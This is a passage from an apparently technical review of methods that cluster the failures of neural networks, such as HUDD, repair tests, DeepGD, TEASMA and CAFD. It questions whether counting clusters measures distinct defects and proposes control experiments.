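More surprisingly, a description could fit a group very well and still be wrong. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. As with the lamp in the earlier example, the shared trait may be just as common among the images that the model gets right. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that misses 10% of zebras with people and a method that groups only those misses, which would suggest that the model misses all zebras with people.

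The students also disagreed about what the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot showed. Three students described each group, and their descriptions all matched for only 25% of the groups and all differed for 30%. Some of the disagreement may come from groups that mix several causes, and some from images that share more than one trait. In either case, the number of causes a team finds will depend partly on who looks at the clusters.

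## Whether removing one cause removes one cluster

After describing a cluster, an engineer still has to test whether one correction would stop its failures, which requires changing something and running the network again. Two failures share a defect if the same correction removes both, even if they look different.

Without a restriction, this criterion would count nearly every pair of failures as sharing a defect, because an engineer could usually remove both by training the network on the two images. She therefore has to design the correction using only one of the failures, and then check whether the other also disappears.

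### Correcting the model or altering the input

Suppose the head-pose network fails on dark images of faces turned left and of faces turned right. An engineer adds dark images of left-turned faces to the training data and retrains the network. If the network now also classifies most of the dark images of right-turned faces correctly, a shortage of dark images probably caused both groups of failures. If results improve only for left-turned faces, each direction needs its own images.

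She could instead brighten the failing images without changing the network. If the network then classifies them correctly, darkness contributed to the failures, but the network will still fail on the next dark image. Brightening might also fix the failures in both groups of faces even when their defects differ, for instance wrong labels on the left-turned training images and a lack of right-turned ones. A change to the images can also fix only some of the failures that share a defect. Sharpening, for example, does nothing for noisy images, even if they share a defect with the blurred ones.

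Altering the input tests whether a condition triggers a failure, but testing whether clusters share a defect requires correcting the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues altered the input when they cut the source tag out of the horse pictures. To show that the two clusters with source tags shared a defect, they would have had to retrain the classifier on pictures without the tags.

### Retraining with HUDD's clusters

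HUDD uses its clusters to choose new training images as well as to sort failures for inspection. The engineer first collects or generates a large set of new images. HUDD compares their heatmaps with those of the known failures and assigns each new image to the cluster that contains the most similar failure, up to a quota. If the test set has $N$ images and the network's accuracy is $a$, the quota for cluster $C_i$ is

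$$U_i = 0.3\,N\,(1-a)\,\frac{|C_i|}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the total number of failures. For the gaze network, this allows about $0.3 \times 132{,}630 \times 0.0405 \approx 1{,}611$ new images in all, and larger clusters receive more of them. The engineer labels only these. HUDD then duplicates images at random until every cluster has as many as the largest one, so that rare causes get equal weight. Finally, the network trains on the new images together with its original training set.

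Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two simpler procedures that label the same number of new images but pick them at random. One trains on all the random images, and the other only on those the network gets wrong. They ran each procedure ten times. The table gives average accuracy on the test set.

| Task of the network | Before | With HUDD | Better random procedure | HUDD's advantage (points) |
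|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 0.43 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 1.40 |
| Points on a face | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 1.40 |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 0.37 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 0.30 |

Retraining with HUDD raised accuracy by between 0.28 and 30.24 percentage points, but it beat the better random procedure by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. For the head-pose network, it removed about 680 of the 1,580 failures and random selection removed about 640, so the clusters account for roughly 40 images. Some of the remaining gain may come from more training alone. Fahmy and colleagues didn't retrain any network without new images, so their results can't rule this out.

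The head-pose result also supports the idea that many of that network's clusters share one defect. The new images showed two faces that were in neither the training set nor the test set. Pictures of these faces chosen at random, without regard to the 17 clusters, produced most of the improvement, as one would expect if a shortage of faces caused failures in many different poses.

HUDD trains on all the clusters at once, so a gain in overall accuracy can't show that the clusters are distinct. Accuracy would rise whether the 17 head-pose clusters came from 17 defects or from one. It would probably also rise if someone sorted the failing images into 17 groups by the time of day they were rendered. The gains from SEDE's generated images have the same limitation.

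The study reports accuracy only on the whole test set, but results for each cluster would have been more informative. Retraining removed only about 370 of the gaze network's 5,371 failures, and some of its clusters need a new output class or a better simulator instead of more images. If the borderline gazes had improved while the straight-ahead eyes kept failing, that would have been some evidence that the two clusters come from different defects.

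### The repair test

Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained on one cluster at a time, which comes much closer to the criterion. They used two networks that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one with 12 layers and one called ResNet20. Their pipeline, which clusters VGG-16 features together with the right and wrong class, had sorted the failures of these networks into 187 and 177 clusters. For each cluster they tested, they took these steps:

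1. They added a random 85% of the cluster's images to the original training set.
2. They retrained the network on the combined data.
3. They measured its accuracy on the other 15% of the cluster.
4. They measured its accuracy on all the other clusters.

They kept the original training set so that the network would not lose accuracy on other images. They tested the ten largest clusters of each network, with five random selections per cluster, for a total of 100 rounds of retraining. Accuracy on each cluster was zero before the repair because the clusters contain only images on which the network failed.

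| Network | Rest of the same cluster | Range | Other clusters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 66.64% | 55–80% | 27.74% | 27.1–28.6% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 56.5–78.4% | 29.80% | 28–31% |

(The ten values for the 12-layer network average 64.64%, so the published 66.64% is probably a misprint.)

Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that images in the same cluster tend to fail because of the same fault, and those in different clusters because of different faults. This result is much stronger evidence than a silhouette score, because if the clusters had been random groups, the held-out images would have done no better after the repair than the images in other clusters.

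The ten largest clusters may not be typical. The 12-layer network had at most about 15 failures per cluster on average, and ResNet20 about 20, so the held-out part of an average cluster would contain two or three images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose large clusters for this reason. Nobody knows whether the roughly 170 smaller clusters of each network would pass the same test.

The figures may also be too high because the researchers clustered failures from both the training set and the test set. Training images made up about 41% of the failures for the 12-layer network and 61% for ResNet20. Retraining used the whole original training set, so unless the researchers left training images out of the held-out part, which their description doesn't mention, the network was tested on some images it had trained on. This would raise accuracy on all clusters, so it could explain part of the 29.80%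 but not the gap between 69% and 29.80%.

### Repetitions on generated images, text and apps

Two later studies changed the clustering but still wanted to count clusters as faults, so they repeated the test. In *GIST*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) look for ways to save time by reusing test inputs generated for one network on another. They want the reused inputs to reveal as many types of fault as possible. Their pipeline takes features from the network under test instead of VGG-16, but still adds the right and wrong class.

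They generated inputs with three techniques. The first slightly changes the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs, the second creates new images with a generative network, and the third swaps words in short film reviews. For each technique, they tested the five largest clusters from each of two networks, with three random splits per cluster. The table gives each technique's average over its ten clusters.

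| Generated inputs | Rest of the same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with changed pixels | 76% | 10% |
| Images from a generative network | 54% | 8% |
| Film reviews with swapped words | 93% | 36% |

The gap is large for all three, but individual clusters vary widely. For one network that classified generated images, repairs corrected 94% of the held-out images in one cluster but only 33% in another. The failures in the second cluster may come from several defects, or from one that retraining on a few images can't remove.

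For the film reviews, training on one cluster corrected up to 54.86% of the failures in other clusters. Tambon and colleagues think this may be because a review is either positive or negative, so any retraining that changes a wrong answer makes it right. They also expected that the clusters would not separate perfectly, because an input may have more than one type of fault.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compare 15 ways of choosing which inputs to label and test. One measure is how many failure clusters the chosen inputs cover, so they too needed to check that a cluster corresponds to a fault. For each of four datasets, they picked three clusters at random from one network and retrained on 85% of each cluster.

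| Dataset | Rest of the same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Road images with steering angles | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps, harmful or harmless | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

This extends the test to apps and to a network that outputs a number, and random selection avoids the bias towards large clusters. The repair results vary as much between clusters as in the earlier study. Among the film reviews, the repair corrected 98% of the held-out failures in one cluster and 56% in another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "each cluster represents a unique fault", but there are only 12 clusters in all, which is few for such a general claim even if the test is sound.

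### Why a cluster might pass without a defect of its own

In all three studies, training on part of a cluster improved performance on the rest of that cluster much more than on other clusters. Something other than a shared defect could also produce this result.

Training on an image tends to help with similar images, whatever caused the failures. Suppose a network has too few neurons in one layer and therefore fails on some faces at every level of brightness from 0 to 1. Adding neurons would correct all these failures, so the network has one defect. A clustering algorithm divides the failures by brightness into four groups of equal width. An engineer trains on 85% of the darkest group, with brightness from 0 to 0.25, and each training image also corrects the failures within 0.1 of its brightness.

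The held-out images in the darkest group all lie close to some training image, so the repair corrects 100% of them. In the next group it corrects the 40% of images with brightness between 0.25 and 0.35, and in the two brightest groups it corrects none, for an average of 13% across the other three groups. A single change to the layer would have removed every failure, yet the difference between 100% and 13% would look like excellent evidence for four defects.

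The example also shows that the repair test tries only one kind of correction, adding images like those in the cluster. The alternative repairs that Humbatova and colleagues found changed the model's settings instead. One such change might remove ten clusters that would each need their own images if the engineer could only add data.

Near-copies make the problem of similarity worse. Tambon and colleagues generated inputs for different networks from the same starting images, and they mention that variants of one image could end up in different clusters and blur the separation. Variants could also end up in the same cluster, some in the 85% and some in the 15%. The network would then be tested on images nearly identical to ones it was trained on. The steering dataset consists of frames from recorded drives, so a random split can also put neighbouring frames on both sides.

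Clusters may also pass because each one groups errors between two classes that the network confuses. If a cluster contains cats that a network mistook for dogs, training on 85% of them will make the network more likely to answer "cat". It will then classify many of the remaining 15% correctly, whether the original problem was darkness, an odd pose or a hidden ear. Its results on a cluster of lorries that it mistook for cars will hardly change.

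Aghababaeyan and colleagues and Tambon and colleagues used the two classes as features, so their clusters are likely to follow confused pairs to some extent. Zhang and colleagues' clusters passed the test without those features, which suggests that confused pairs are not the whole explanation. The film reviews allow only two kinds of error, so a network that had only become more likely to answer "positive" should also have corrected many failures outside the cluster, but the network corrected just 16% of them. Similarity between the reviews in a cluster could still explain that result.

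All three studies also report the repaired networks' accuracy only on failures. A network that answers "cat" more often will correct some misclassified cats but may misclassify some dogs it used to get right. Keeping the original training set should limit these new errors, but they would have to be counted to tell whether the repair improved the network overall.

### Controls for similarity and confused classes

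A few more rounds of retraining could separate these explanations. The simplest control is a random group of failures the same size as a cluster. An engineer retrains the network on 85% of the random group and measures how many of the other failures it then gets right. This background rate includes the effects of extra training and luck. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that repairs helped other clusters a little because the faults were related. If retraining on random groups also corrects about 28% of other failures, related faults aren't needed to explain the improvement.

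Random groups can't test whether similarity alone is enough to pass the test, because their members aren't similar. One could check this by picking a failure at random and adding its nearest neighbours until the group is as large as a cluster, ignoring cluster borders. If training on such groups corrects two thirds of their held-out members, similarity is enough, and the algorithm's borders have no special meaning.

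To test whether the clusters only reflect confused classes, an engineer could group the failures by just their correct and predicted classes. If a group of all cats mistaken for dogs does as well as the published clusters, the clusters add little to a table of which classes the network confuses. She could also train the network on one of two clusters of cats mistaken for dogs. If the two come from different defects, most of the other cluster should remain uncorrected.

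The most revealing control splits one cluster in two. The split must be based on the features, for example using k-means with two groups, because a random split would repeat the original test. The engineer trains on one half and tests on the other. If the cluster has a single defect, the repair should work almost as well on the second half as on held-out images from the first. If accuracy on the second half falls to the background rate, either the cluster contained two defects or the test classifies any two groups that look different as distinct. The second explanation is much more likely if this happens with nearly every cluster.

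None of the three studies ran these controls. Their repeated random splits guard against a lucky selection of images, but every split has the same pair of classes and the same similarity between training and held-out images. The published gaps are therefore compatible with one defect per cluster, several defects per cluster, or one defect shared by many clusters.

### A matrix of repairs

The three papers also average over the other clusters, which can hide the fact that two clusters share a defect. Suppose a head-pose network has four clusters of failures: dark faces turned left, dark faces turned right, blurred faces and faces with visible teeth. An engineer repairs each cluster in turn and records the share of failures in every cluster that the network then gets right. The last row shows the results when she retrains without adding any failures. All the numbers are invented.

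| Trained on | Dark, left | Dark, right | Blurred | Teeth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, left | 70% | 64% | 26% | 28% |
| Dark, right | 61% | 68% | 27% | 25% |
| Blurred | 27% | 29% | 66% | 24% |
| Teeth | 25% | 26% | 28% | 72% |
| No added failures | 25% | 26% | 25% | 24% |

Repairing either cluster of dark faces repairs most of the other, so these two clusters probably have one defect. To compare repairs more exactly, let $R_{ij}$ be the accuracy on cluster $j$ after training on cluster $i$, and let $B_j$ be the accuracy on $j$ with no added failures. The share of the repair that carries over is

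$$T_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij} - B_j}{R_{jj} - B_j}$$

The ratio is $(64 - 26)/(68 - 26) = 0.90$ from left-turned to right-turned dark faces and $(61 - 25)/(70 - 25) = 0.80$ in the other direction. It is $(29-26)/(68-26) = 0.07$ from blurred faces to right-turned dark faces. The matrix therefore indicates three defects rather than four, with left-turned and right-turned dark faces sharing one.

The published studies summarise such a matrix with two averages, which here are 69% for a cluster's own repair and 32.5% for the other clusters. These figures are similar to those for ResNet20, and a reader who saw only these averages would conclude that the network had four distinct faults.

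With more clusters, averaging almost hides a shared defect. ResNet20 had 177 clusters, so the average accuracy on other clusters after each repair covers 176. If a repair corrected 69% of one of them and 29.6% of the rest, the average would rise by only about 0.2 points. The small variation in this average between repairs is therefore not evidence that each repair affects only its own cluster. The average would also nearly hide a repair's effect on clusters with the same pair of confused classes. With 90 possible pairs, a typical cluster would share its pair with only one or two others, and even a complete repair of those would barely raise the average.

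Publishing the matrix for the ten largest clusters would need no additional training, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues had already run each repaired network on the other clusters. A matrix for all 187 clusters of the 12-layer network would need retraining 935 times, five for each cluster, and the small clusters would give unreliable results. An engineer could instead start with pairs of clusters that she suspects share a defect.

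The matrix won't always be symmetrical. Training on blurred faces might correct most of the errors on noisy faces, while training on noisy faces corrects few of the errors on blurred ones. One batch of blurred images would then deal with both clusters, so in practice they can be treated as one defect, but an engineer who tried only the noisy images would think there were two.

A low number on the diagonal is also hard to interpret. The gaze network's cluster of straight-ahead eyes comes from one clear defect, a missing class. But if the engineer adds these eyes to the training data with the old labels, the network still has to choose among eight directions that don't fit, and it may well keep failing on held-out examples. The cluster would then do badly in the repair test, although it matches a single defect better than almost any other in the literature. The test would have to allow adding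 a class as a repair.

### Adding and removing suspected conditions

Retraining is expensive, and many engineers can't retrain the system they use, but they can still check a suspected triggering condition by altering the inputs. *TRUE* does this for language models by adding suspected conditions to solved problems and removing them from failed ones. It finds the conditions by grouping similar problems into clusters and having a language model compare the failed solutions with correct ones.

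Because several conditions can be present at once, the method tries combinations of them and gives each condition a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one member adds to a group. For a condition $i$ in a set $F$ it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's result on problems with the conditions in $S$. In other words, one adds the conditions in every possible order and averages the change that condition $i$ makes. Suppose a model fails on 10% of problems with neither of two conditions, on 30% with a hidden constraint, on 20% with an extra step and on 80% with both. The hidden constraint adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its value is 40 points. The extra step adds 10 or 50, so its value is 30.

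The two values add up to the full increase of 70 points, but they don't show how the conditions interact. Removing the extra step from a problem with both conditions would lower the failure rate by 50 points, from 80% to 30%, although the step's Shapley value is only 30 points. An engineer who wants to know whether a failure has one cause or needs two should look at the failure rate for each combination of conditions.

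The experiments cover six clusters of problems in mathematics, logic and code, with five conditions each. In one cluster of mathematics problems, calculating an area had the highest value, 0.37. In a cluster about loops in code, an unconditional update had the highest value, 0.27. When the author repeated the analysis on samples of 5 to 40 problems, the sets of conditions overlapped fairly well, but their order was much less stable. Even with 40 problems, the rank correlation was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means the same order. An engineer can therefore use the method to find conditions that may matter in a cluster, but hardly to decide which one to deal with first.

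Adding an area calculation also makes a problem longer, and longer problems may be harder whatever was added, so harmless changes of the same length would help as a control. The model stays the same throughout, so the values also can't show whether two conditions come from one weakness. Overlooked constraints and logical inconsistencies both ranked high in the cluster of logic problems, and a single change in training might reduce both.

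### Varying a driving failure around its cause

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the suspected cause of a simulated driving failure fixed and varies everything else. It starts with 30 runs chosen from 169 failing runs that a search program found in Autoware, an open driving system. A language model reads each run's scenario and recorded events and writes down a mechanism, such as another road user partly blocking the route and the car entering the area without slowing down. The model then proposes variants that should preserve the mechanism but have different weather, routes or positions. Fixed rules turn these proposals into scenarios, and the simulator runs them.

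For comparison, the same six language models proposed variants using only a summary of the scenario and the name of the violation. Each approach produced 180 scenarios. Two doctoral students judged from videos and recorded data whether each variant failed through the original mechanism.

| Result | With the mechanism | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 94 | 87 |
| Same mechanism, clearly | 65 | 53 |
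| Same mechanism, clearly or partly | 99 | 80 |

The difference in clear cases could be due to chance ($p = 0.104$), but the difference including partial cases probably isn't ($p = 0.011$). Describing the mechanism seems to help somewhat, but it helped least in runs that involved a collision, which might matter most. In those runs, 8 of 72 variants with the mechanism clearly preserved it, compared with 11 of 72 without.

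Even when the language model was given the mechanism, 94 variants ended in some violation but only 65 clearly failed in the original way. Cao and colleagues point out that two collisions can come from different interactions between the road users. In one of their examples, a collision scenario was varied without guidance, and the car ran a red light instead. A cluster of failures grouped by outcome, such as collisions, may therefore contain several mechanisms, and changing one detail of a scenario can replace one mechanism with another.

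A mechanism in this sense still describes what happens on the road. The car may fail to slow down because it didn't see the other road user, predicted the wrong path or braked too late, and each cause would need a different correction. Cao and colleagues intend their variants for engineers who want to check whether a change to the driving software has really removed an old failure. An engineer could test a repair by correcting the software for one scenario and running that scenario's variants, which differ in weather and position but keep the suspected cause, and then running the variants of other failures. The study did not change the driving software.

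## Counting clusters as distinct defects

Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue for counting faults instead of failures, as testers of ordinary software already do. Suppose one set of test images makes a network fail a thousand times, always because the network's training data contains no dark images, and another set makes it fail ten times for ten different reasons. The second set gives an engineer more to correct, even though it produces far fewer failures. Since nobody can list the faults in a trained network, Aghababaeyan and colleagues count clusters of failures. Later studies use the same count to compare testing methods, so any error in it can change which method looks best.

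### From clusters to fault detection rates

Under this approach, a test set "detects" a fault if it contains at least one image from that fault's cluster. The table gives the clusters for the six networks in the 2021 study. LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 are small networks of an older design. The failures come from both the training and the test images.

| Network and images | Failures | Clusters | Test images left out as noise |
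|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 9,270 | 85 | 58 |
| LeNet-1, handwritten digits | 11,296 | 137 | 72 |
| LeNet-4, clothing | 6,793 | 141 | 101 |
| 12 layers, CIFAR-10 | 2,880 | 187 | 56 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3,575 | 177 | 78 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 3,160 | 147 | 213 |

*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) reused these cluster counts as the number of faults in each network. Its method, also called DeepGD, selects images for a tester who has many unlabelled images but can label only a few. It measures the uncertainty of the network's prediction for each image with the Gini score, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.18, and two equal probabilities give 0.5. A genetic algorithm then searches for sets of images that have high uncertainty and differ from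 one another.

To compare DeepGD with other methods, they defined a fault detection rate. If $F$ is the set of all faults, $S$ the selected images and $F_S$ the faults that those images detect, the rate is

$$\mathrm{FDR}(S) = \frac{|F_S|}{\min(|S|, |F|)}$$

The denominator is the largest number of faults that the selection could have detected. Suppose a network has four faults. If ten images detect all four, the rate is 100%. If only three images are selected, and two fail because of the same fault while the third doesn't fail, the rate is 33%, because they detect one of a possible three faults.

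With 100 images, DeepGD's rate was between 39% and 59%, on average two percentage points above the next best method for each network. For five of the six networks, one percentage point equals one cluster. DeepGD's lead over the next best method is therefore zero to four clusters, and could result from one defect being split across a few clusters.

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) uses the count to judge whether a test set is good enough before anyone labels it. The method clusters the network's failures on its training images and draws many subsets of those images. For each subset, it calculates the share of clusters detected and a score that needs no labels, such as how well the subset exposes small random changes to the network. It then fits a curve that predicts that share from the score. The best version predicted the share for new test sets with a typical error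 of nine percentage points.

That is accurate, but it still predicts a share of clusters. To find the actual rate for a test set, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assign each failing test image to the cluster with the nearest core image from training, so a test image can never reveal a new fault. If a head-pose network failed on an unfamiliar face that appeared only in the test set, the method would divide those failures among the faults it had already found. The researchers assume training and test images have similar distributions, which would make such cases rare.

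*CAFD* (2026) also ranks methods by this rate. Its network trained on CIFAR-10 has 319 faults, the one trained on CIFAR-100 has 690, and the one trained on the much larger ImageNet has 5,801. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, its method detected 75 faults and the next best detected 68. With 300 images, the method detected about 171, but its rate fell from 75% to 57% because the denominator grew from 100 to 300. The rate is therefore useful for comparing methods at the same test-set size, but not for comparing test sets of different sizes.

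The wording became more confident from study to study. In 2021, the cluster count was described as an approximation. *DeepGD* states that each cluster "represents a distinct fault". *CAFD* defends the approach as "well-established" and cites three earlier studies that used it, including *DeepGD* and *TEASMA*. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute the finding that images in a cluster share a fault to plots of the images' features, but these plots showed only that the images had similar features. The evidence about faults came from the repair test.

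### Different counts for similar networks

Four combinations of network design and dataset appear in both the 2021 study and TEASMA. The table's failure counts for TEASMA are estimates based on the networks' rounded training accuracy.

| Network and images | 2021 study: failures | 2021 study: clusters | TEASMA: failures | TEASMA: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 9,270 | 85 | about 2,400 | 307 |
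| LeNet-4, clothing | 6,793 | 141 | about 3,600 | 512 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3,575 | 177 | about 1,500 | 191 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 3,160 | 147 | about 4,400 | 607 |

For handwritten digits, the TEASMA network classifies 96% of test images correctly, compared with 88% for the other network. Yet it has more than three times as many "faults", from about a quarter as many failures. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups trained their networks differently and TEASMA clusters only training failures. A more accurate network could also have more defects if they are rarer.

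A simpler explanation is that the clustering settings differed. For each network, both groups tried many UMAP and HDBSCAN settings (more than 500 in the 2021 study) and chose among them largely by silhouette score. A smaller minimum cluster size can split one loose cluster into several tight ones, which may well raise the score. The digit network with 307 clusters has a score of 0.88, and the one with 85 has 0.64. Neither score shows which count is closer to the number of defects.

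Different studies sometimes report similar counts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found 718 clusters for a ResNet152 network trained on CIFAR-100, and *CAFD* gives 690 for the same design and dataset. This suggests that the procedure can be repeatable, but it doesn't show that each cluster is a distinct defect, because a procedure that always split each defect into five clusters would be just as repeatable.

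### Counting faults when the answer is known

Ordinary programs allow a better check, because a programmer can plant a fault and later remove it. Cellier, Ducasse and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mining-based Techniques*, use a short program that decides whether three lengths form a scalene, isosceles or equilateral triangle, or no triangle. They made eight faulty versions, each with one changed line, and combined the changes to study several faults at once.

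One of the changes is in line 84, which should recognise isosceles triangles whose first and third sides are equal. The fault makes the program answer "not a triangle" for lengths of 5, 3 and 5, and "isosceles" for lengths of 9, 2 and 2, which can't form a triangle. Restoring the line corrects both errors, even though they are opposites.

Suppose we add two more of the eight changes, in lines 74 and 79. The program now has three faults and fails in four ways:

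| Correct answer | Program's answer | Faulty line |
|---|---|---|
| isosceles | not a triangle | 84 |
| not a triangle | isosceles | 84 |
| equilateral | not a triangle | 79 |
| scalene | not a triangle | 74 |

We count four faults if we group the failures by both the correct and the wrong answer, and two if we group them by the wrong answer alone. Both counts are wrong, and the failures don't show which is too high and which is too low. A programmer can find the correct number by restoring the lines one at a time and rerunning the tests.

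Programs also leave a more useful record of each failure. Cellier and colleagues record which lines each test runs, then search for lines with a high "lift", which is the failure rate of tests that run the line divided by the failure rate of all tests. If 10% of all tests fail but 40% of the tests that run a certain line fail, that line's lift is 4. Both kinds of failure caused by line 84 occur in tests that run it, so the record connects them even though their outputs are opposites. An ordinary image classifier puts every image through the same layers, so a list of the operations it ran would be the same for every failure.

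Even with such records, quick ways of sorting failures can go badly wrong, as with the hundreds of supposedly unique crashes that come from one bug. A software team attempting parallel debugging, in which each programmer works on a different fault, might then assign the same fault to everyone. The team would discover the mistake as soon as one programmer's fix stopped the other crashes. Researchers who count a network's clusters without fixing anything can't discover duplicates this way.

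### Equal, at least, or in the right order

A cluster count could be used as the number of defects, as the minimum number of defects, or as a way to rank test sets. Each use requires the clusters to have different properties.

The number of clusters equals the number of defects only if each defect forms exactly one cluster and none appears only among the noise points. Evidence from planted causes suggests that this doesn't happen. A pipeline that also used VGG-16 and UMAP had a redundancy ratio of 6.21, and at that ratio 187 clusters would correspond to about 30 causes. This is only a rough guide, since that pipeline used DBSCAN and didn't include the right and wrong classes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues don't claim that the two numbers are equal, and they acknowledge there is "no direct way" to check the accuracy of their estimate.

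They do suggest that the count is a minimum, because the images they left out as noise may reveal further defects. The house-number network would then have at least 147 defects, and up to 360 if each of the 213 noise images had its own defect. The count would still be a minimum if two defects had merged into one cluster, but it may not be if one defect can form several clusters. For example, if three defects produce 12 clusters and five noise images each have a separate defect, the network has eight defects, fewer than the supposed minimum of 12.

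Noise and merging lower the cluster count, and splitting raises it. Tests with planted causes produced both splitting and merging, and no study has measured which effect is larger for natural failures, so there is little reason to treat the count as the minimum number of distinct defects.

Ranking seems to ask for less. To decide which of two test sets is better, a tester needs only the right order, and this is how DeepGD and CAFD mainly use the count. But uneven splitting can reverse the order, as in this invented example:

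| Defect | Clusters it forms | Clusters that set A detects | Clusters that set B detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dark training images | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| A missing class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong labels for half-closed eyes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Too few neurons in one layer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total clusters | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Total defects | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Set A scores higher than set B, with six clusters to four, although it reveals only two defects and set B reveals all four. Counting clusters can misrank test sets even if every defect splits into the same number of clusters. With three clusters per defect, a test set that detects all three clusters of one defect still scores higher than a set that detects one cluster from each of two defects.

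The ranking is reliable if the test sets detect about the same number of clusters for each defect they reveal. Errors from chance differences in this number should largely cancel out over many comparisons, but not if one method systematically spreads its images over more clusters of the same defect. Bartlett and colleagues' comparison of search tools depends on the same condition, because it counts clusters of trajectories as types of failure.

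For small test sets, the cluster count differs little from the failure count it was meant to replace. The 12-layer network should fail on about 17 of 100 randomly selected CIFAR-10 images. In the *DeepGD* experiments, such selections detected an average of 14 clusters, so most failures counted as separate faults. With 500 images, the figures are about 85 failures and 62 clusters. DeepGD's own selection of 100 images detected 59 clusters, so it must contain at least 59 failures, and a simple failure count would also have shown its large advantage over random selection. Only the small differences between the leading methods depend much on how the clusters divide the failures.

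### Diversity and faults measured with the same features

The main finding of the 2021 study is that more diverse test sets detect more faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues measure diversity with VGG-16's features. If each row of a matrix $V$ lists the features of one image, the geometric diversity of the set is

$$G = \det(VV^{\mathsf{T}})$$

For two images with two features each, $G$ is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two feature vectors span. Images at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.2)$ span an area of 0.2, so their diversity is 0.04. Images at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0.9)$ span an area of 0.9 and have a diversity of 0.81. With more images, the area becomes a volume in more dimensions, and near-copies shrink it towards zero.

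For each network, they drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated the rank correlation between a set's diversity and the number of clusters it detected. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in all 30 cases. For four of the networks, it was between 0.25 and 0.39, so diversity accounts for roughly 6% to 15% of the variation in rank. They expected only a moderate correlation because clusters are an imperfect estimate of faults, and they suggest that a better estimate would raise the correlation.

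The clusters also come from VGG-16's features, so a test set's diversity and its number of "faults" could rise together even if the network has only one defect. Suppose every failure comes from one layer with too few neurons, and the failing images look quite different from one another. Clustering by appearance would divide them into many groups, and a test set of varied images would tend to include failures from more of these groups than a set of near-copies.

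In preliminary experiments for the same study, the researchers found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of images that fail, which makes this concern more pressing. If diverse sets don't contain more failures, they can detect more clusters only if fewer of their failures share a cluster. Whether two failures share a cluster depends mostly on VGG-16's features, along with the right and wrong classes. The researchers would say that avoiding redundant failures is the benefit of diversity. That is true if the clusters are defects, but the correlation between diversity and detected clusters can't show that they are.

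The built-in link may be weak. The researchers calculate diversity over all the images in a test set, most of which the network gets right, while only failures can add to the cluster count. The clusters also depend on the two class labels and UMAP, so a set that is diverse by the original features may not be spread over many clusters. But the correlation isn't strong either, so a weak link might be enough to produce it.

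A related problem would be that diverse samples simply cover more clusters of every kind. To rule this out, Aghababaeyan and colleagues compare failure clusters with ordinary clusters, which are formed from the whole test set. The table gives the correlations between the two counts.

| Images in the sample | 12 layers, CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5, digits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | −0.27 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
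| 300 | −0.04 | −0.002 |
| 400 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

The only significant correlation is the negative one, −0.27. The paper's conclusion that no confounding factor explains its main result seems too strong. With 60 samples, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant. Suppose diversity has a correlation of 0.3 with both the number of failure clusters and the number of ordinary clusters. If diversity is all that connects the two numbers, their correlation with each other should be only about $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. Detecting that reliably would take about a thousand samples. Even if diversity had a correlation of 0.7 with the number of ordinary clusters, the expected correlation between the two numbers would be 0.21, still below the threshold.

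The check could also fail for a simpler reason. If the digits formed about ten large clusters, one for each numeral, nearly every sample of 100 images would contain all of them. The number of ordinary clusters would then hardly vary, so it couldn't correlate much with anything. The results are evidence against a strong general tendency for some samples to cover more clusters of every kind, but they are little evidence for or against a link as weak as the one in question.

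A more direct test is to invent failures by picking 1,700 images at random from those the network got right and giving them random wrong classes, then cluster them in the same way and count how many clusters each sample covers. These images have no defect in common, so if diversity still correlated at about 0.3 with the count, the published result could be explained without defects. Another option is to calculate diversity with one feature extractor and form the clusters with a quite different one. If the correlation disappeared, it probably came from the shared features.

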